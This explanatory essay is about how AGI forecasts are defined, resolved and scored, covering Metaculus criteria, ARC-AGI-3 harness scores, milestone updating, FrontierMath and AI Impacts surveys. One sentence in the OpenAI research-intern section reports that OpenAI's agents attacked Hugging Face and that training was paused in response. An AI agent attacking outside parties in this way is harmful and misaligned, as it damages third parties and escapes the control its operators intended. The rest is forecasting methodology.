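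An average can also hide failures. Manifold's copy of the question requires at least 75% in every subject of the exam set and 90% overall. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves the March 2026 text, which keeps only the 90% average. The set has 57 subjects, and each question has four possible answers. Under the later wording, a system could guess blindly in five subjects, scoring 25% in each, and still pass by averaging a little over 96% in the other 52. Few capable systems would have such strange scores, but the change affects what every forecast on the question means, including those made before it.

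Someone then has to judge the evidence. For both questions, Metaculus accepts a "confident credible statement" by the system's developers, who may have a large financial interest in the answer. For the general AI question, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses in good faith can also decide by majority vote. That question closes in December 2199, beyond its author's lifetime, so it needs a plan for replacing this panel.

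The Forecasting Research Institute uses a panel vote instead of a fixed test. Its event occurs when more than half of the panellists agree that AGI, as the institute defines it, exists. Developers do not make the decision, and the panel can consider evidence that nobody foresaw in 2026. But the panel can vote without anyone having tested a single occupation, and its membership may be very different by then. Forecasters are also partly predicting what the panellists will believe, and the panellists could be wrong.

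### Tests that age or disappear

The Loebner Prize has not run since 2019, and it never awarded its silver medal. Metaculus had a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, on which five forecasters gave a median date in July 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous", so none of the forecasts proved right or wrong.

The weakly general AI question survived the end of the Loebner Prize because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the silver medal, but Metaculus's administrators had to study transcripts of old contests to work out how hard the judges' questions should be. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one in which someone is trying to make the machine fail. The forecast date may therefore depend mostly on the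 details of the old contest.

The other criteria have aged in less obvious ways. In 2020 it was reasonable to limit the system to fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. Companies now train their models on enormous amounts of text and seldom publish it, so outsiders can't check whether a system meets the limit, and a much more capable system might exceed it by accident. AI companies also have little reason to spend time on *Montezuma's Revenge*, so a system might be able to explore all 24 rooms years before anyone tests it. Many fixed tests also become too easy to tell good systems apart, a problem the next section discusses.

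Forecasters can plan for a test's disappearance by naming a replacement. For the pronoun puzzles, Metaculus allows a "comparable data set", so the question can still be resolved, but someone has to decide what is comparable. Forecasters can also declare in advance that a question is void if its test disappears. This avoids arguments about the result, but forecasts on that question go unscored.

### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

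People can still argue about a current test when the score is known. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, like small video games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the test. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release its model GPT-6 Astra, the foundation published two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

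Both scores were for the same model, but with different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The 62.7% came from the Foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and the Foundation treats it as the figure to compare with other models. The 99.9% came from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to help its model manage the information it has received so far. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", and The Next Web responded with the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

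Harnesses also affect coding results. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a study in which researchers changed only the tools, context and feedback available to a model called GLM-5.1, and its success rate on 100 tasks rose from 52.5% to 65.5%. Testing models with a common harness shows which is better, but customers will use Astra with whatever OpenAI builds around it, so the higher score may be closer to what they can buy. If someone had predicted in August that an AI system would score 95% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026, without specifying a harness, two honest strangers could have disagreed about whether the prediction came true.

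The larger argument was about whether Astra is AGI. A report in Expansión was titled *AGI has arrived*, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that it had. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. None of the six definitions above includes ARC-AGI-3, so even an undisputed score of 99.9% on it would not, on its own, have satisfied any of them.

### Rewriting "AI will soon do a scientist's job"

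In 2025 Benaich's team predicted that AI agents would make "a meaningful scientific discovery", from hypothesis to finished paper. A year later three groups had reported discoveries, but the team gave itself only partial credit because there was no broad agreement on how significant they were. The word "meaningful" made the prediction hard to score, and a forecast of when machines will be able to do "a scientist's job" would be even harder to score.

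Some researchers use the Nobel Prize as the standard. Sarma and colleagues mention the Nobel Turing Challenge, which is to build an AI that makes discoveries worthy of the prize. The Nobel committees are independent and everyone would hear their decision, but they often wait decades before honouring a discovery. The prize also sets a standard that most scientists never come close to meeting.

A question about ordinary research might read as follows. It is an invented example.

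> Will an AI system on general sale pass the following trial before 1 January 2031? Each autumn, a named academy of sciences randomly selects 40 research questions in computational biology from proposals that a public funder approved in the past year. For each research question, the AI system and a scientist write separate papers from the same data. A different scientist takes each question, and each has a doctorate and two to five years' further experience. The scientist has three months and may use any software that was on sale at the end of 2026. Nobody may help the AI system after it receives the question, and running it may not cost more than the scientist's pay. Three specialists choose the better paper by majority vote, without knowing which one the AI system wrote. The system passes if they choose its paper for at least 20 of the 40 questions and find errors that overturn the conclusion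 in no more than four of its papers. This forecasting question is void if no system has passed and the academy has held no trial since the end of 2028.

Suppose in 2029 a system wins 23 comparisons, but five of its papers contain errors that overturn their conclusions. Both strangers must answer that the system failed, even if they disagree about whether the error rule is too harsh or too lenient.

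Luck still affects the result. A system exactly as good as the scientists has about a 56% chance of winning at least 20 comparisons. A system that would win only 40% of comparisons in the long run has about a 13% chance, and if five such systems entered and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about even. Requiring 25 wins would exclude nearly all of these weaker systems, but it would also reject about 92% of systems that are as good as the scientists. Whoever writes the question has to decide whether it is worse to pass a weaker system or to reject one that matches the scientists.

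The new question also leaves out much of what the original sentence meant:

- Scientists run laboratory experiments, decide which questions are worth asking, train students and persuade funders. None of this is in the trial.
- Success in computational biology might not carry over to geology or medicine.
- A competent three-month paper is a poor guide to whether AI could make the rare discovery that changes a field.
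- The reviewers may prefer a clearly written paper to a better idea, and developers who know the rules can train their systems to please reviewers.
- A company could have such a system in private use for a year or more before selling it, and the question would miss that period entirely.

Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting platforms have to narrow AGI to something they can verify, and that narrower targets are usually easier to reach, so the platforms' dates are probably earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions. Some frameworks set the threshold by how much computing went into training a model instead of judging its abilities. Sarma and colleagues think this can appeal to policymakers, because computing may be easier to observe than ability, but they call it crude. The amount of computing doesn't determine what a system can do, a developer can stay just below the threshold,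 and companies often keep the figures secret.

### Abilities that arrive at different times

Some object that better criteria can't solve the problem, because there is no single event to define. AI is already far better than most people at some tasks and worse than a child at others. Benaich calls these abilities "spiky", and in his experience they can get worse from one model version to the next. Sarma and colleagues accept that abilities may stay uneven instead of levelling out into general competence.

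Suppose human intelligence consists of ten abilities, and machines reach human level in one of them in each of these years: 2022, 2024, 2025, 2026, 2027, 2028, 2030, 2033, 2038 and 2050. AGI arrives in 2028 if it means more than half of the abilities, in 2038 if it means nine of them, and in 2050 if it means all ten. Three forecasters who each used a different one of these definitions would give dates spanning 22 years, even if they all predicted the sequence perfectly. Real surveys show even larger gaps when the wording changes, as a later section describes.

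Sarma and colleagues largely grant the point, calling AGI "a family of related concepts", but reply that the choice between those concepts has practical consequences. A system might do most office work without being able to form and pursue goals of its own, the ability that worries many safety researchers. In policy exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations varied widely with the definition of AGI they used and how much time they thought they had. Sarma and colleagues also expect that some dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, may come before AGI under any definition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore base their safety rules on particular dangerous abilities.

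Their reply leaves AGI without a single date, but each ability can still have its own. The objection is also weaker against a definition as strict as the Forecasting Research Institute's. If a system has to succeed in every mainly non-physical occupation, the event has a clear date even when progress is uneven: the date when a system succeeds in the last occupation. That may be too late to be useful. In the invented sequence, a government that waited for all ten abilities would act in 2050, twelve years after machines had matched people in nine of them.

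## Choosing milestones on the way

A forecaster who gives a 40% chance of AGI before 2032 may have to wait more than five years to find out whether it arrives. Most people who rely on the forecast have to make decisions sooner. Forecasters therefore look for milestones, which are observable events on the way to AGI, each with its own criteria and date.

One way to find milestones is to work backwards. Suppose someone expects that by the end of 2030 an AI system will do three-month research projects in computational biology as well as a trained scientist, in a trial with 40 projects. What should the system manage before then? An invented answer might be:

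- by the end of 2027, it writes the better paper on half of a set of one-week projects;
- by the end of 2028, it writes the better paper on 10 of 40 three-month projects;
- by the end of 2029, no more than four of its 40 papers contain an error that overturns the conclusion.

If the system loses all 40 comparisons in 2028, the forecaster learns two years before the deadline that the forecast was probably too early.

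### What makes a milestone useful

A good milestone is one that people outside the company can check. It has a date, because an undated claim such as "AI will get better at research" can never be proved wrong. It is hard to game, so the easiest way to reach it is to build the ability it stands for. It is also more likely to happen if human-level intelligence is near than if it is far away.

That last condition is easy to overlook. Nobody would learn anything about AGI if the prediction "A leading AI company will release a new model next year" came true, because it almost certainly will whether AGI is five years away or fifty. The prediction has this flaw even though it is observable and dated, and no company could fake the result for long.

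The effect of a milestone on a forecast can be calculated. For the forecaster who gives AGI before 2032 a 40% chance, AGI arrives before 2032 in 400 of 1,000 possible futures. Suppose a milestone has an 80% chance of happening this year if AGI is coming before 2032, and a 30% chance if it isn't. The milestone then happens in 320 of those 400 futures and in 180 of the other 600. If it happens, AGI arrives before 2032 in 320 of the 500 remaining futures, so the forecast rises to 64%. If it doesn't happen, AGI arrives before 2032 in only 80 of the 500 remaining futures, so the forecast falls to 16%.

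The table adds two other milestones, with the same starting point of 40%.

| Chance of the milestone if AGI comes before 2032 | Chance if it doesn't | Forecast after a success | Forecast after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 64% | 16% |
| 95% | 85% | 43% | 18% |
| 10% | 1% | 87% | 38% |

After a success, the ratio between the two chances determines how much the forecast should change. A milestone with chances of 95% and 85% barely moves the forecast when it happens, because it was likely either way, but missing it would cut the forecast by more than half. If the chances are 10% and 1%, a success should convince nearly anyone who accepted those numbers, while a failure means little. A planner who wants early warning of either outcome needs some milestones of each kind.

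In every row, the two possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each is, average to the original 40%. So a forecaster who thinks a coming test can only raise the estimate has made a mistake, and should raise it now.

Several milestones together can change a forecast a lot. Suppose two milestones each have an 80% chance of being reached if AGI is near and a 30% chance if it isn't. Reaching both would raise a forecast from 40% to 83%, provided that they are independent once we know whether AGI is near. If both are mathematics tests that the same models always pass or fail together, the second success adds no information.

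The 80% and the 30% are judgements that people will disagree about, so they should write down their own figures before the result is known. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have passed professional examinations and beaten tests meant to last for years, yet no single success changed policy much, partly because people were still arguing about what each one meant. A sceptic who wrote down chances of 80% and 75% beforehand may move only from 40% to 42% after a success. That position is consistent, but it is much less convincing if the sceptic chooses the figures after seeing the result.

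### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described two goals for the company's AI systems, The Information reported. The systems were to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and "more advanced AI research" by March 2028. Five months later, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) called the intern-level system an "autonomous AI research intern". According to a summary of the article, it would handle tasks that take a person a few days.

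On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that does clearly specified research work "under human direction", including jobs that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The length of those jobs matches the description from March. But "under human direction" is a weaker condition than "autonomous", and "including" leaves unclear how many of the longer tasks the system must complete, or how often.

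OpenAI also judged the result itself, "according to our measurements", and describes those measurements as preliminary. It used another AI agent to classify the outcomes of tasks that its researchers had given its coding agents, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and those tasks take a day at most, not a few days.

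The announcement is consistent with the intervention rate, because an intern who needs some help is still an intern. But an outsider with the same data could as easily have said that OpenAI missed the goal. A definition with a pass mark, such as "completes 70% of a random sample of three-day tasks without help", would have settled whether OpenAI met the goal.

Some of the company's other figures are more precise but less relevant. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace. High-level planning was only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

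OpenAI adds that many of its staff think agents are speeding up research, but such impressions have been wrong before. Sarma and colleagues cite a controlled trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. The trial used tools from early 2025, and today's are much better, but it is still a good reason to prefer measured results to the opinions of the people doing the work.

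Perhaps the announcement should not move a forecast of AGI very far. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI research may need more automation just to keep up its present pace, in which case an automated intern would appear even if AGI were distant. Outsiders also saw only a claim in September that the goal had been met. A company that defines the goal and judges its own work is likely to make such a claim whether AGI is near or distant, so the announcement is closer to the milestone with chances of 95% and 85% than to the one with 80% and 30%.

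The goal for March 2028 is more important but so far even less exact. OpenAI describes an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Heaven describes a full research system made of many agents, and Pachocki imagines "a whole research lab in a data center". Fortune describes a system that could set its own research questions. A system might meet one of these descriptions two years before another.

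If OpenAI misses the 2028 date, it may be because it paused work for safety reasons. In the summer of 2026 it paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and it says it will slow down or stop again if it can't make a system safe enough. Criteria written now could allow for this by testing what the best existing system can do, instead of whether OpenAI has finished its project. Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI companies should record the share of code and experiments that agents produce, and the kinds of problem that researchers delegate to them, in a standard form that trusted outsiders could inspect. They think if AI ever substantially automates more than half of AI research, anyone who expects AGI to be far off will have to reconsider.

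### AI 2027 as a list of dated claims

The scenario *AI 2027* is easier to check than most stories about the future because it attaches quantities to dates. In September 2026, for example, the largest AI company in the story earns money at a rate of $38 billion a year. Todd compares this with Anthropic's actual rate of around $65 billion. Readers can use such figures to check whether the world matches the scenario before its ending, in which superhuman AI has arrived.

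Revenue is easy to track, but it is a poor guide to how close AGI is. Companies and journalists report it, and it is hard to fake for long when investors are about to see the accounts. But real revenue was about 70% above the figure in the story, while the scenario team estimated that events as a whole had moved at only 70–90% of the story's pace. Businesses may pay a great deal for systems that are useful but still far from superhuman.

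The same team's forecasts also include a much more informative stage, the Automated Coder, a system that the leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose between them. If AGI is decades away, such a system is unlikely to exist next year. This stage is difficult to observe because no company is ever likely to face that choice. Someone has to estimate what the company would choose, and the best evidence is inside the company.

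Forecasters often face this trade-off between what is easy to see and what is informative. They can look for a substitute that outsiders could test, such as an AI system that can complete, without help, software projects that last several weeks. Sarma and colleagues count this among the signs that would give them reason to reconsider. Another substitute is the length of task that AI systems can complete, which is the basis of a method explained in a later section.

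### A roadmap without dates

In October 2009 a group of AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee to plan a route to human-level AI. The resulting roadmap, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), presents seven scenarios as milestones, each a set of tasks in a particular environment. In one, a system learns to play video games that its developers have never seen. In others, it attends preschool, works through children's school reading lessons, or joins a high school class as a figure on a screen.

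The most vivid milestone is the Wozniak test, named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The robot has to knock on the door, explain why it is there to a householder who knows nothing about robotics, find the kitchen and the coffee, make it the way the householder likes it, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. Adams and colleagues think the test would be extremely hard to cheat, because kitchens vary so much that the only practical way to pass is to build a robot that can learn household tasks in general.

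The roadmap gives no years or probabilities. Adams and colleagues placed the scenarios on a map of child development but deliberately left the abilities and tasks unordered. Some researchers expected to build perception and movement before language, while others planned to start with language and logic. A fixed order would have favoured one camp, and the roadmap was meant to get them to cooperate. This caution looks sensible now, since language models have passed professional examinations without first learning in a robot preschool.

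ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games described earlier, tests something close to the roadmap's video-game scenario. But because the roadmap gave no dates, we can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra succeeded at the games earlier or later than the group expected, so we can't use the result to judge how well the contributors understood the problem.

Adams and colleagues suggested a way to describe partial progress. They listed 14 broad areas of human ability, from perception to social interaction. A system that did well on tasks covering 25% of these areas, in several scenarios, would represent interesting progress towards AGI. At 50% the progress would be very substantial, and at 90% its creators could say they were almost there. This assumes that the remaining areas are no harder than the others. Sarma and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a system that surpasses people in 80% of domains may be very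 close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. Goertzel (2014) later concluded that tests for partial progress are more controversial than tests for having reached human level.

Adams and colleagues also saw that a developer could game a long list of tasks by writing a separate narrow program for each one and adding a switch to choose between them. They proposed setting a few dozen related tasks in an environment the developer couldn't know in advance, such as any preschool rather than a particular one. The coffee test likewise takes place in an unfamiliar kitchen.

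### The short life of FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. The hardest problems, called Tier 4, can each take a specialist several days. In July 2025 a high score on Tier 4 looked like a distant milestone, because the best model solved 6.3% of the problems and most leading models solved none (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*).

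The prediction market Manifold soon had a question about it, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, with a deadline of 31 December 2025. The rules specified the web page that would settle the question and counted only a model's first attempt at each problem. One surviving copy shows a 50% chance of a score between 10% and 20%, and about a 2% chance of 90% or more.

OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro then scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and its successor, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 38%. In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and says that the model "saturates" the test, meaning that its score is too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish it from a better system.

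Each of these scores is between two and three times the one before, although the step from 6.3% to 13% looks far smaller than the step from 38% to 97.6%. Todd admits that his forecasts were too slow partly because he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as much less progress than a rise from 10% to 20%, when both are a doubling. A test that begins with very low scores can therefore seem hard for years and then, within months, become too easy to measure further progress. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks, or standard tests of this kind, often saturate within two years of release.

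Epoch also found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and released a new version in June 2026. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed another seven, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If the errors in all 19 had caused the grader to reject correct answers, even a perfect mathematician could have scored no more than 62%, and a forecaster's milestone of "90% on Tier 4" would have been impossible to reach.

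Astra took a corrected version of the test that the 2025 models took, so the scores at the start and end of the 14-month rise aren't strictly comparable. The corrections can't explain most of the rise, though, because the best model of July 2025 would have scored under 40% even with credit for all 12 corrected problems.

A smaller correction came three weeks after the Manifold deadline, which shows how awkward corrections can be for a dated question. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that on 23 January 2026 Epoch found faults affecting two Tier 4 problems, one of them in its own grading program, and regraded some models' earlier answers. Anyone who bases a milestone on a benchmark should specify the version and whether later corrections count.

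Developers may also have seen a benchmark's answers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day the company announced a new model's score, as Sarma and colleagues recount. In the original version, Epoch AI used 48 Tier 4 problems for scoring. OpenAI has had access to 28 of them, with their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, the reverse of what cheating would produce.

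Scores on other tests are more suspect. When researchers removed one of the answer options from questions in MMLU, a widely used exam for AI models, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57% of the time, so the questions may have been in its training data. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Sarma and colleagues recommend keeping some problems secret, replacing questions regularly and using several tests that are likely to stop being useful at different times.

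A model may pass a sound test honestly and still be unable to do the job. Each Tier 4 problem has a known answer, which the model submits as a short computer program, but mathematicians usually work on questions nobody has answered. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of five models on 68 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all of which the mathematician Thomas Bloom considered significant and difficult. For each problem, a model had one attempt, $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

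That result makes Astra look weaker than it is, because translating a proof into Lean can be a huge job in itself. One AI-generated solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines of code in Lean. With more attempts and bigger budgets, Astra solved five of the 68 at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

A forecaster would still have been right to treat the rise on Tier 4 as a sign that AI would soon contribute to mathematical research. Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and original mathematics, and thought this was one reason his forecasts had been too low. By October 2026, he writes, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems and had apparently solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward, though confirming that result may take years.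 The 3% on the Erdős problems, however, gave no support for treating Tier 4 as a sign that AI could do everything a mathematician does.

### Questions that close within two years

Because any single test can fail in many ways, Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer many questions. They propose frequent tournaments about AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a public record of each forecaster's accuracy. Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, but a forecaster who answers 30 one-year questions every year from 2027 will have 150 scored answers by the end of 2031.

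The period they chose makes sense for other reasons too. Less than six months ahead, a forecaster can often do well by assuming little will change. More than two years ahead, the test may have saturated or disappeared, and the forecaster finds out too late to learn much from the mistake.

Their main precedent is a tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. Scoring the forecasts identified people and methods that did much better than the baseline, so users could give their forecasts more weight. In a smaller experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated how well AI would score on benchmarks. By the second year the AI experts had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters were still underestimating progress. Nobody would have known which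 group had learned from its errors without dated questions and a second round.

Such tournaments have limits. Skill at short-term questions may not carry over to forecasting AGI, and organisers will be tempted to ask about whatever is easiest to measure. If AGI arrives within a year or two, there will be hardly any rounds to learn from.

Forecasting milestones in a tournament also doesn't establish how far each one should move the forecast of AGI. For that, organisers would have to ask forecasters for the chance of AGI before 2032 if the milestone happens, and the chance if it doesn't. A forecaster who answered 64% and 16% for a milestone with an even chance of happening would have committed in advance to a new estimate in either case. Organisers can check within a year whether forecasters were right about the milestone, but whether they were right about its connection to AGI will remain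 unknown until AGI arrives or 2032 begins.

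## What experts, forecasters, company heads and the public expect

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half of the researchers estimated how many years it would take for the chance of such machines being possible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that they would be possible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

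*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports raw answers that differ widely between the two halves of the sample. Researchers asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance gave a median of 20. Those asked for the chance after a given number of years gave a median of 30% at 20 years, and didn't reach 50% until 40 years. AI Impacts had divided the researchers at random, so the difference must come mostly from how the question was asked, not from what they knew about AI.

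Forecasts from other groups come in different formats. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel for the chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and then for the year, assuming it does. The technology site Cybernews reports how many researchers expect AGI within two years, in three to five years, and so on. Company heads usually give their forecasts in interviews, and choose which event to date and whether to attach a probability.

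### The latest figures

AI Impacts ran its newest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The figures below come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A Romanian report, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), describes the much smaller Cybernews survey. The range for company heads comes from technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025), and the Metaculus dates come from the site's own list of AGI questions.

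| Group | Event | When asked | Sample | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 1,580 for the whole survey | 2042 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | December 2024 | Same survey | 2098 |
| AI researchers (Cybernews) | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a trained person | October 2026 | 103 | 2029–2031 |
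| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | April–May 2026 | Standing panel | About 2057, or 2050 if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters (same panel) | Same event | April–May 2026 | Standing panel | 2047 if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus forecasters | Weakly general AI | July 2026 | About 1,800 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus forecasters | General AI | July 2026 | About 1,900 | October 2032 |
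| Company heads | "Human-level AI", as each defines it | By late 2025 | Public statements | 2026–2029, not a median |
| The public (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | April–May 2026 | Members of the public | 2037 |

Of the 103 researchers in the Cybernews survey, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The first two groups add up to 46.6%, so the median respondent expected AGI in three to five years.

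### How AI Impacts turns answers into a date

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its 2023 survey, everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,778 responses. The 2022 survey, which covered only two of those conferences, received 738.

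Each respondent gives three points, such as 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years and 90% in 50 years. To fill in the years between, the team fits a gamma distribution, a smooth, lopsided curve whose shape depends on two numbers. A computer adjusts these numbers until the curve passes as close as possible to the three points. The team then averages all the respondents' probabilities for each year and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%.

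A curve with only two adjustable numbers can't usually pass through three points exactly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years of the survey, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, a serious distortion of the answer. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that matched every answer, however, the combined result hardly changed.

The choice between mean and median matters much more. Suppose five researchers put the chance of some event by 2050 at 2%, 3%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%, so a report could present the same five people as fairly hopeful or very doubtful. Using the mean is worse when the answers are in years. When people were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that all occupations could be automated, the median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 because a few people wrote enormous numbers.

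Adamczewski prefers medians and combines the questions about tasks and occupations into a single estimate. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, although the choice greatly affects the dates. He is much more confident that anyone who presents the survey should show how much researchers disagree. A quarter of the researchers put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

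### Every task and every job

AI Impacts calls the first event in the table "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and the second "full automation of labour". It has asked about both in all four surveys.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
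| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Some reports give 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey, which is the figure AI Impacts first published before it made small changes to its code and data.

Portfolio points out that the expected wait for HLMI fell by 27 years, from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. Eight of those 27 years are time that passed between the two forecasts, and the other 19 are a change of forecast. Most of that change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The change looks less dramatic beside an older survey, which Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Their median expert gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050. The 2024 forecast implies a date of 2042, which is still in that range, although the two surveys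 sampled different people.

The gap between the two columns is very hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation of labour should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date. Yet researchers surveyed in 2023 put full automation 69 years later than HLMI. For both questions, AI Impacts told them to consider only what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore work such as jury service, where it matters that a person does it.

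Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the forecasts for HLMI and full automation are 69 years apart, but they note two differences in how they asked. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That can't easily explain such a large gap unless researchers think a long interruption to science is very likely. Also, people who answered about full automation had first considered four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first would probably lead people to choose a later date.

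In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two ways respondents may have misread the questions. They may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have given the date when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction not to.

There is some evidence against both. When researchers named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and healthcare with 56. This means many of them weren't thinking mainly of manual trades like plumbing. On adoption, the Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* gives an even chance that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. Others expect adoption to take longer,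 but few would say seven decades.

Averaging also widens the gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation. Adamczewski found that the probabilities researchers gave for full automation by 2080 or 2100 formed two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. The average passes 50% in 2116, but few researchers thought that was the date with even odds. Among respondents who supplied the years, the raw median for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for full automation. These medians are 50 years apart before any curve fitting or pooling, so most of the gap comes from the answers themselves.

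Researchers' other answers don't fit together well either. Between 2022 and 2023 their date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but their dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average. In 2023 they gave an even chance of HLMI within 24 years, and an even chance of AI solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Both of these forecasts could be right, because a machine could be better than people at everything and still be unable to solve problems that people haven't solved. But they suggest that many respondents answered each question separately, without a single picture of the future in mind.

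People who quote the survey usually give only the HLMI date. Adamczewski found that the HLMI date has been reported far more widely than the date for occupations, although AI Impacts gives both equal prominence.

### AI Impacts' answers to its critics

Critics have mostly complained about who took part. In 2023, 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted responded. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that about 10% is normal when a survey goes to more than 20,000 people, and that a recent survey of AI researchers with similar methods had a response rate of only 4%. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts showed most questions to a random fraction of respondents. Some critics mistook this for many respondents skipping questions, but on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

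A low response rate does little harm if the people who reply hold the same views as those who don't. Critics suspect that researchers who worry about AI are more likely to reply. Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that AI Impacts paid people so that the less interested would take part too. Among those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit in protest over the questions about human extinction. Respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines put the risk of extinction or a similar disaster at a median of 5%, the same as everyone else.

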